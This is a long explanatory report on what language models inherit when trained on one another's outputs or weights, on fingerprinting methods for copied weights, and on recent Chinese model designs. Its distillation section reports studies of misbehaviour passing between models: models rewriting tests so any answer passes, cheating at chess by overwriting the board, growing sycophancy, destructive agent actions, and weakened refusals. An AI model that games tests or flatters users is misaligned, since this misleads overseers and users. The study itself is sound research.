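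A good match on these tests can identify a style and a likely teacher, but the strength of the match doesn't reliably show how much text the student learned from. Rawat and colleagues needed only 32 examples to identify a teacher, while Moonshot allegedly collected millions of replies, and the tests could give a clear result in either case.

They also can't establish how any influence from Claude reached K3. Training on Claude's replies, on transcripts bought from a reseller or on Claude's grades of K3's answers could each have moved K3's style towards Claude's. The teacher may also not be the original source of the answers. If a laboratory has one model rewrite another's answers before training on them, nobody yet knows which of the two the reference method would identify.

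A teacher model can be detected even when the student learned little from it. Rawat and colleagues' method correctly identified the teachers of two students that improved by very different amounts. A small Qwen model trained on Llama's answers went from 67.3% to 68.7% on a test of school mathematics, while a Gemma model trained on GPT-OSS's answers went from 38.1% to 53.4%. Kimi K3's style is therefore a good reason to think that Claude influenced its training, but it doesn't show how much of K3's programming skill came from Claude.

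## What does a model inherit from another model's outputs?

A student model can inherit its teacher's values and faults as well as its skills, sometimes from text that shows no sign of them. It doesn't reliably inherit its teacher's refusals, and training on a teacher's harmless answers can even weaken the refusals the student already had.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from another model's outputs even though they never mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, the copy acquired the preference. If the teacher had been told it loved cats, the copy might answer a question about its favourite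 animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

The numbers carry a statistical trace of the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then generated random lists with the same frequencies. In Pythia, a family of small research models, these random lists passed on 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists. In OLMo models the figure was only 5–36%, so the order of the numbers probably mattered more in those models.

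More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. They steered a Qwen model to cheat in every game and had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. An unsteered copy trained on the lists, and on the steered model's probabilities for its most likely tokens, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Models trained on the outputs of models without the trait cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

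Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a mathematical argument that depends on a shared starting model. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student both start with weights *w*, and that fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's new output, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

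*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly towards the teacher, whether the input is a list of numbers or an essay about cats, unless the teacher's change has no effect on that output.

A separately pretrained student has a different matrix, *K*, so its step is *K*ᵀ*Jd*, which may not point towards *d*. A weight at a given position may also have a different function in each model. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, but it suggests that hidden traits should pass much more easily between copies of one model than between separately pretrained models.

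### Transfer between separately trained models

Experiments that train one model on numbers generated by another mostly support this. In the original work, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. For example, OLMo named cats in 1.7% of answers after training on numbers from a Qwen model that preferred cats, compared with 1.5% before.

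*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data and found a weak effect between different models. After training on a million lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. Llama 3.1 8B named cats in a few percent of its answers after training on the lists, compared with none of 1,000 answers before.

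Tang and colleagues tested the need for a shared start most thoroughly, though on small base models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the models differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. When one model was Pythia and the other was OLMo, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. A shared start is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without one.

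When the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, preferences passed even between different models, in 26 of 30 pairs. A laboratory can train a student this way with an open-weight teacher, but not with the text that Claude returns to a customer.

Kimi and DeepSeek's main models were pretrained separately from Claude and GPT, so they are unlikely to pick up much through such faint patterns. The risk is greater among the many models that different companies build from the same open weights. If two companies start from the same Qwen model and one trains its version on the other's outputs, that version could pick up a hidden fault even if every visible example of the fault is removed from the outputs first.

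### What ordinary answers pass on

Laboratories distil solutions and explanations rather than lists of numbers, and traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers. One plausible reason is that models trained on similar human writing associate words with similar things, whereas a model's associations with a number such as 845 may be specific to its weights.

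Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested this with answers to science and reasoning questions. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid such harm. They gave both versions the same questions and kept only correct answers, none of which involved a harmful request or a refusal. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one version's answers and tested them on management decisions in which meeting an objective could hurt people.

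| Model | Avoids harm: harm-accepting version or its student | Avoids harm: harm-avoiding version or its student | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (student) | 31.0% | 58.7% | 28 |
| IBM's Granite 4.1 8B (student) | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23 |

Granite, an American model, thus reproduced about three quarters of the difference between its two Chinese teachers after training only on their correct answers. A Mistral student also shifted in the expected directions. But the effect was weaker when a Mistral model was the teacher, and students taught by Granite barely differed. The researchers did not find out why, so we can't predict from this experiment how much Kimi would learn from Claude. They also made their teachers differ on purpose, and ordinary models may differ less.

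Rewriting the answers didn't remove the effect. When Tang and Yen had three other models paraphrase them, the harm-avoiding teacher's students still avoided harm more often in every combination. A laboratory that rephrases Claude's answers could therefore disguise their style and still pass on some of Claude's tendencies.

A teacher can also pass on a tendency without writing any of the answers. When the students wrote their own answers and the Qwen teachers only supplied probabilities for each token, Granite avoided harm in 33.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one. This result is relevant to laboratories that use Claude to grade answers, though a single grade for a whole answer contains much less information than a probability for every token.

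A model can also pick up another model's opinions from its ordinary answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to side with particular political, educational or religious groups in surveys. They then fine-tuned other "student" models on the Llamas' answers to 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. The students' survey answers shifted towards those of the Llamas in every set of conditions. The shift was smallest in Qwen3-1.7B, the only Chinese student.

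### Flattery, cheating and overconfidence

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces a fault in OLMo 3 7B, an American model in real use, to one stage of its post-training. In this stage, the model sees a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and learns to favour the preferred one. For about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

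To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked OLMo factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong. OLMo gave up the right answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. The training data contained no examples of a model wrongly giving in. However, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, was much more sycophantic than Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, and OLMo learned the difference. When the researchers trained it on only the Qwen pairs, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the original increase, so how a laboratory uses a teacher's answers can matter as much as what they contain.

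Cheating can pass from a Western model to a Chinese model trained on its outputs. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at an arithmetic puzzle set as a programming task. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test so that any answer passed. The researchers followed common practice and kept every attempt that passed, including the successful cheats. These made up 1.2% of the final set, or fewer than 200 examples.

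After fine-tuning on o4-mini's attempts and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its own attempts, almost always by rewriting the test. It did not learn to cheat from the same reinforcement learning alone. The training examples contained only summaries of o4-mini's reasoning, so hiding the full reasoning did not prevent Qwen2.5-7B from learning to cheat.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the same training but rarely cheated, so whether a model learns to cheat depends on the student as well as the teacher. Two other Qwen models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without any examples from o4-mini. Cheating on tests is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a Chinese coding model learned to cheat from GPT or Claude.

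An agent trained on a record of another model's actions can copy that teacher's good or bad conduct. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that handle several cases correctly, then wrongly treat a forbidden case the same way because it looks similar. The paper compares students trained only on the actions of one of two teachers. A Qwen model avoided the error, and so did its students. NVIDIA's Nemotron was prone to it, and its students often repeated it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of an unsafe teacher became more destructive when their instructions were ambiguous but largely obeyed explicit prohibitions, so a safety test made up of clear rules could miss the change.

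There is less evidence about honesty, which includes whether a model's confidence matches its knowledge. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answered mathematics questions with 74.5% average confidence but 44.7% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. A student could also become overconfident by copying a well-calibrated teacher, because it may adopt the teacher's confident tone on questions that only the teacher can answer. Whether good calibration transfers to smaller student agents is "largely untested", according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

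### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, but it offers no experiment to support this. The claim is partly true by definition, because a distilled model can't copy filters or account checks that run outside the original model. It could, however, learn refusals that were trained into the original model if its training data included them.

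Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took small models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them on harmless instructions, using larger, safety-trained models from the same families as teachers. For comparison, they trained other copies on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the test where distillation weakened safety the most.

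| Student | Before | After distillation | After fine-tuning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The teachers' caution did not protect the students, which supports Anthropic's view. But for Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher did about as much damage, so the main cause was probably further training on harmless tasks rather than distillation. The format of the examples also mattered. When the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, Qwen's rate was 17.8% after distillation, almost the same as before it.

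A developer can also restore refusals afterwards. Tang and Yen gave their students general safety training with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Among students of the unmodified Qwen teacher, compliance with harmful requests fell from 21% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 9% to 0.5% for Granite. The same training was less effective at removing the tendency to accept harm in management decisions. Before the training, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified teacher, by 15 points for Qwen and 17 for Granite. After it, the gaps were 13 and 7 points. A distilled model could therefore pass a refusal test and still act on a tendency it got from its teacher.

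Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for standard assistants, but were better at protecting private information. Developers can also distil safety deliberately by training a student on a teacher's reasoning about harmful requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that how safe the students became depended on which teacher they learned from.

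Chinese models trained on Claude's outputs most likely inherit a mixture of skills and behaviors. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax mainly sought Claude's skill at coding and using tools. Claude's replies to such requests would contain few refusals, but a model trained on them could learn how Claude behaves when a task goes wrong, including any shortcuts that passed the tests. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

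## Which models are built on another developer's weights?

Nobody has shown that any of the eight leading models, Chinese or Western, was built on a rival's weights. The practice is common among models just below the frontier. Chinese companies have built on Meta's Llama, and American companies now sell models built on Kimi and DeepSeek.

### What a copy carries over

A developer that copies an architecture builds a network of the same shape and sets its weights to random numbers. The new model's facts and errors therefore come from its own training.

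If the developer instead continues training from published weights, its model starts with everything the earlier one learned. Further training changes the model most in the areas the new data covers, so a company that trains it for programming may leave its knowledge of history and medicine almost unchanged. Hidden traits also pass more easily between models that began with the same weights, as the experiments with lists of numbers showed.

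Relabelling means selling someone else's weights under a new name with little or no further training. A customer who uses the relabelled model to check the original's answers is asking the same model twice.

### Borrowed designs

In November 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, and a developer on Hugging Face pointed out that the model used Llama's architecture with two components renamed. 01.AI replied that it had trained the weights from scratch, called the renaming an oversight and restored the original names. A matching architecture is no evidence of copied weights, although the renaming looked like an attempt to hide the use of Llama's design.

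Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, with more experts and fewer attention heads. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders can check whether Moonshot borrowed the weights as well as the design. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) describes a test for this.

The test starts with the table in which a model stores a row of *n* numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If one model descends from another, its table should look like the other's with the columns reordered, plus some changes from training. Software finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other and measures how closely it matches a simple reordering. The match, *c*, can be at most *n*. For unrelated models the rotation is effectively random, and the probability of a match at least this good is at most about

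*p* = *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2),

where *n*! allows for all the possible reorderings. For a small Qwen model with *n* = 896, *c* has to exceed about 102 before it counts as evidence at all.

Zhang threw away that model's table, gave it a different tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was only 94.5, so the test missed the relationship. After 12 billion, it was 325.9, and *p* was about 10^−20,806. In another experiment, models with different random starting weights showed no significant match even when trained on the same text, so the test detects inherited weights rather than shared data.

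The weights of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 show no significant match. A developer could hide a relationship from this test by rotating the weights, but nothing suggests that Moonshot did. K2 appears to be a separate model with a similar architecture.

### Accusations of copied weights

In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that reads images. Users soon noticed that its code and structure closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had built on Meta's Llama 3. The strongest evidence of copying was that Llama3-V could read rare ancient Chinese characters that the Chinese team had trained its own model to read. Zhang treats this as a general method, in which a developer trains its model on obscure questions whose answers an unrelated model could only guess. The two students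 apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper accusing Huawei of copying from Alibaba, and Huawei denied it the next day (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei made Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, usually by copying parts of its network to serve as the experts, and then training it further.

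Yoon and colleagues compared the four matrices, usually called Q, K, V and O, that each layer of a model uses for attention, which relates one token to others. They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which gives four curves across the layers of a model. They then rescaled the curves and correlated Pangu's with Qwen's. The correlations ran from 0.867 for Q to 0.973 for O, with a mean of 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a documented parent, such as a version of Llama that NVIDIA had fine-tuned, also had nearly the same curves as their parent.

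Critics doubted, with good reason, that such a crude statistic could prove that one model was built from another. It reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single number, so each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Any two curves that rise steadily with depth will correlate at nearly 1, even if the models' weights are unrelated, and two laboratories with similar training methods might well produce such curves independently. Models within the Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so the score is a rough guide to whether models are related. The main comparison covered twelve models, or 66 pairs, which is too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927.

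The method did recognise known family relationships, but it did not score perfectly on a benchmark that Ruichong Zhang used to compare such tests. Even a perfect score wouldn't give the odds of coincidence for one pair that people singled out because it looked suspicious.

The accusers also found a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", the journalist Zhang (2025) reported in TMTPost, a Chinese business site. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which an open licence allows, but it is little evidence about the weights. Huawei said it trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and followed the open code's licences. A former employee claimed otherwise, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). The accusers' analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Ruichong Zhang's paper lists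 Pangu's origin as unclear, which seems right. If the accusation is true, China has one fewer independent model, but its models are no more dependent on Western ones.

### American products on Chinese weights

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor, launched Composer 2 as its own model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user passed on reports that people had spotted the Kimi name in the model's technical settings. The user also quoted Kimi's licence, which requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently.

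Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*). Moonshot said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership, and that it was proud Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). When people asked in October 2025 whether the first Composer was also built on an open model, one of Cursor's researchers avoided the question (Willison, 2025).

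Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all Chinese, among the base models the company considered. Cursor compared the candidates on how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a file through dozens of edits, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

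The reinforcement learning adjusted all the weights and changed how the model behaves as well as its skill. Cursor rewarded good communication and coding style, and penalised the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. It also watched for new bad habits, such as putting long reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added rewards to correct them. Composer 2 therefore probably has much of Kimi's general knowledge but many working habits from Cursor's training.

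Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same Kimi weights. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total computing. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate attempts at tasks, so this figure doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge came from Moonshot. The dependence may be temporary, since Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing.

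The American company Deep Cogito built its 671-billion-parameter model, Cogito v2.1, on DeepSeek-V3's base model, according to *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), a study that looks for family resemblances in models' one-word answers.

### Fingerprints from single words

When asked to choose at random, models tend to favour certain answers, which differ from model to model. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. In July 2026 Bruckner gave 165 models ten such requests, including ones for a colour, an animal and a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each request 30 times.

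To compare two models on one request, let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of their answers and *M* the average of the two. The distance is

*D* = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*),

with logarithms to base 2. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model always picks 42 and the other picks 42 half the time and 47 otherwise, the distance is about 0.31. Bruckner averaged the distances over all 40 combinations of request and language.

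| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| A model with itself, using two halves of its answers | 0.140 (median) |
| The same model run by two different suppliers | 0.227 (median) |
| Two different models | 0.463 (median) |
| Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 0.141 |
| Cogito v2.1 and its three nearest DeepSeek models | 0.268–0.308 |
| NVIDIA's Llama-based Nemotron Super 49B and Qwen models | 0.303 |

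The study checked whether a service is running the model it advertises with an AUC of 0.971. This means that a randomly chosen comparison of a model with itself will give a smaller distance than a randomly chosen comparison of two different models 97.1% of the time. The AUC falls to 0.880 when the two sets of answers come from different suppliers. Identifying a model's family is much harder. Guessing that a model belongs to the same family as its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

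The most striking result is for Palmyra X5, which Writer, an American company, markets as its own model. Its answers were about as similar to Qwen3's as two halves of a typical model's answers are to each other. Writer may have built Palmyra X5 on Qwen's weights with little further training, or the service Bruckner tested may have been running a different model from the one it advertised. Bruckner makes no accusation and lists harmless reasons why a service's answers might deviate. Comparing the two models' weights could settle the matter, but outsiders would need access to Palmyra's.

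The other results show why closeness alone doesn't prove descent. Cogito, which is built on DeepSeek's weights, is a distance of about 0.3 from DeepSeek's models. Nemotron is also about 0.3 from Qwen's models and farther from every Llama model, even though NVIDIA built it from Llama 3.3. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the signs of a model's origin. NVIDIA has also used Qwen to write training text for other projects, so some of the similarity may come from Qwen's outputs.

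Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Ant's Ling-2.6-1T also fall near Qwen. This is weak evidence that either company used Qwen's weights, because Qwen was the largest family in the study, with 30 models, and half the models that the nearest-neighbour rule assigned to it belonged to other families.

Models trained on the same text can resemble each other as strongly as models that share weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that 32 open models predicted as most likely to follow 250 short prompts. After a correction for words that are common everywhere, models trained separately on identical data scored 0.35 for similarity. Models fine-tuned from a known base scored 0.33 with that base, and models with no documented connection scored 0.17. The first two figures rest on only three pairs each, but they suggest that similar answers alone don't show that one model was built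 on another's weights. Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base models of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. The correct base was always among the two closest candidates, but was the closest only once.

Comparing weights directly is much more reliable. The method in Zeng (2026), *AWM*, correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. But it requires the weights of both models, so outsiders can't use it on Claude, GPT or Composer.

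### Many brands, fewer lineages

Grouping models by the weights they started from gives families that mix nationalities.

| Original weights | Models built on them |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (US) | NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B (US); MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student (China) |
| Qwen (China) | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 (Singapore); possibly Palmyra X5 (US) and Pangu Pro MoE (China) |
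| Kimi K2.5 (China) | Composer 2 and 2.5 (US) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | Cogito v2.1 (US) |

A buyer can calculate the effective number of lineages in a set of products as 1 / Σ*s*², where *s* is the share of the work that goes to each lineage. Suppose a company divides its work equally between Claude, Composer 2, Cogito v2.1, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of these products are American, but Composer 2 is built on Kimi's weights and Cogito v2.1 on DeepSeek's. Two fifths of the work therefore goes to Kimi's lineage, two fifths to DeepSeek's and one fifth to Claude's. The effective number is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, and four fifths of the work depends on weights that originated in China.

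This count can overstate how alike the products are, since Nemotron's answers came to differ greatly from Llama's despite their shared weights. It can also understate the similarity. Kimi K3 and Claude share no known weights and would count as two lineages, yet K3's prose reads like Claude's and Anthropic says Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. For the leading models, training on each other's outputs probably threatens independence more than shared weights do. Shared weights matter more among the cheaper and more specialised products built from open models, where the developer's nationality is a poor guide to where the weights came from.

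## Do different designs and training methods make models behave differently?

Chinese developers have redesigned how their models process text and how training adjusts the weights, mainly to get more out of a given amount of computing. The new designs clearly change what a model costs to train and run. In small experiments, one new training method also changed how well models learned rare facts. Researchers mostly compare designs by cost, loss and test scores, so it is largely unknown whether any of these changes affect a model's dispositions.

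### Many small experts

A language model is a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

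A fine-grained mixture has many small experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 for each token, Kimi K2 uses eight of 384, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on any one token. In Moonshot's tests on small models for *Kimi K2*, a model that used one expert in 48 reached the same loss with about 41% less computing than a model that used one in eight.

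If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little. DeepSeek-V3 corrects this by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed step, depending on how often the router has chosen it. K3 instead calculates the correction from the whole distribution of scores, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

### Attention over long texts

In standard attention, each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query *q* with the key *k* of each earlier token by computing the score *q* · *k* / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep every token's key and value in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

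*DeepSeek-V4* describes a design that reduces both the computing and the cache needed for long texts. In about half the layers, the model merges every four tokens into one cache entry. A small scoring network, the indexer, compares the current token with all these entries, and the attention step uses only the best matches. The smaller version, V4-Flash, uses the top 512 (*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, 2026), out of about 250,000 entries in a text of a million tokens. Most of the other layers merge 128 tokens into each entry and use all the entries, roughly 7,800 for a text of that length. The model also uses the most recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later design in which several layers share one cache, which reduces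 it further.

Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has no growing cache. Each attention head (one of many copies of the attention step that run side by side) keeps a table of 128 × 128 numbers, however long the text is, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. When a new token arrives, the head first fades the old table, at a different rate for each row. It then looks up what the faded table, *S*, returns for the new token's key *k*, and corrects that answer towards the new value *v*:

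new *S* = *S* + *b k* (*v* − *S*ᵀ*k*)ᵀ.

The number *b*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. This error, or delta, gives the method its name.

A fixed-size table can't hold everything in a long document, so K3 uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention in the other 24. Those 24 layers still need a 22.9 GiB cache for a million tokens, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that this is about a thirteenth of what Meta's far smaller Llama 3.1 70B would need.

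Attention Residuals, another Moonshot design, change how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the next layer receives the total. By layer 90, layer 1's output is a small part of the sum. With Attention Residuals, each layer instead receives a weighted mix of earlier outputs, and the model learns how to set the weights. To save computation, K3 groups its layers into eight blocks and mixes the blocks' outputs. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the design brings a small but consistent improvement for about 4% more training cost and 2% more running cost. DeepSeek tackled the same problem by splitting the running sum into several parallel streams, a design it calls manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC).

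### Muon, Adam and QK-Clip

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in each weight, into an actual change. For years the usual choice was Adam. Let *W* be a matrix of weights, *M* a running average of its gradients, *V* a running average of their squares and *η* the step size. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, Adam's update is

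*W* ← *W* − *η M* / (√*V* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam applies this to each weight separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It splits *M* into independent directions, *M* = *P* Σ *R*ᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of each direction, and then discards the strengths:

*W* ← *W* − *η P R*ᵀ.

Suppose *M* has the rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). Its strong direction, in which the two inputs change together, has strength 5, and its weak direction, in which one input rises as the other falls, has strength 1. Without its averaging, Adam keeps only the sign of each entry, so both rows of its step are (1, 1) and the weak direction disappears. Muon's step has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives both directions the same strength. A fact that appears rarely in the training text may produce only a weak direction, so Muon could plausibly learn it faster than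 Adam.

When Moonshot tried Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, attention scores soon passed 1,000, which can make training unstable. Moonshot therefore added a rule, QK-Clip, which applies after each training step to any head whose largest score *s* in that step was above a threshold *τ*. The rule multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(*τ*/*s*). Each score is a product of a query and a key, so every score in that head is multiplied by *τ*/*s*.

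K2's threshold was 100. If a head's largest score is 400, *γ* is 0.25 and √*γ* is 0.5, so the software halves the head's query and key weights. On the same input, the score of 400 becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100, and a score of 80 in the same head becomes 20. A head whose largest score is 90 does not change. K2's heads share part of their keys, so Moonshot leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by *γ*, which has the same effect. Only a few heads needed clipping, and K2's loss never jumped suddenly during pretraining.

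### Where the ideas came from and who uses them

Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced Muon in a 2024 blog post. Moonshot adapted it to very large models, and DeepSeek and Z.ai now use it too. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to its small experts, which keep Muon's extra computation low, and partly to training software that happened to suit the method. DeepSeek-V4 doesn't need QK-Clip, because it rescales queries and keys before comparing them.

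KDA also builds on Western research. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report on the method, presents it as a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and NVIDIA published in 2024.

| Idea | Origin | Models that use it, or a version of it |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | US researchers | Kimi K2 and K3, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 |
| Delta-rule attention | Western researchers; KDA version from Moonshot | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, AliceAI |
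| Sparse attention with an indexer | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot | Kimi K3, AliceAI |
| mHC | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3-Flash, Motif 3 (Korea) |

Chinese developers borrow heavily from one another. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's sparse attention and mHC. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced K3's 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses KDA, Attention Residuals and DeepSeek-V3's method of balancing experts. European researchers have also begun to extend KDA in *Complex KDA* (2026).

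DeepSeek's best-known export is probably GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method for reinforcement learning that it introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper. The model writes several answers to one question and software gives each a score *r*. Each answer's advantage is then

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers pass a test and score 1 while the others score 0, each pass gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The group's average replaces the second large model that older methods train to predict scores. In 2025 Mistral used a modified version for its Magistral reasoning models.

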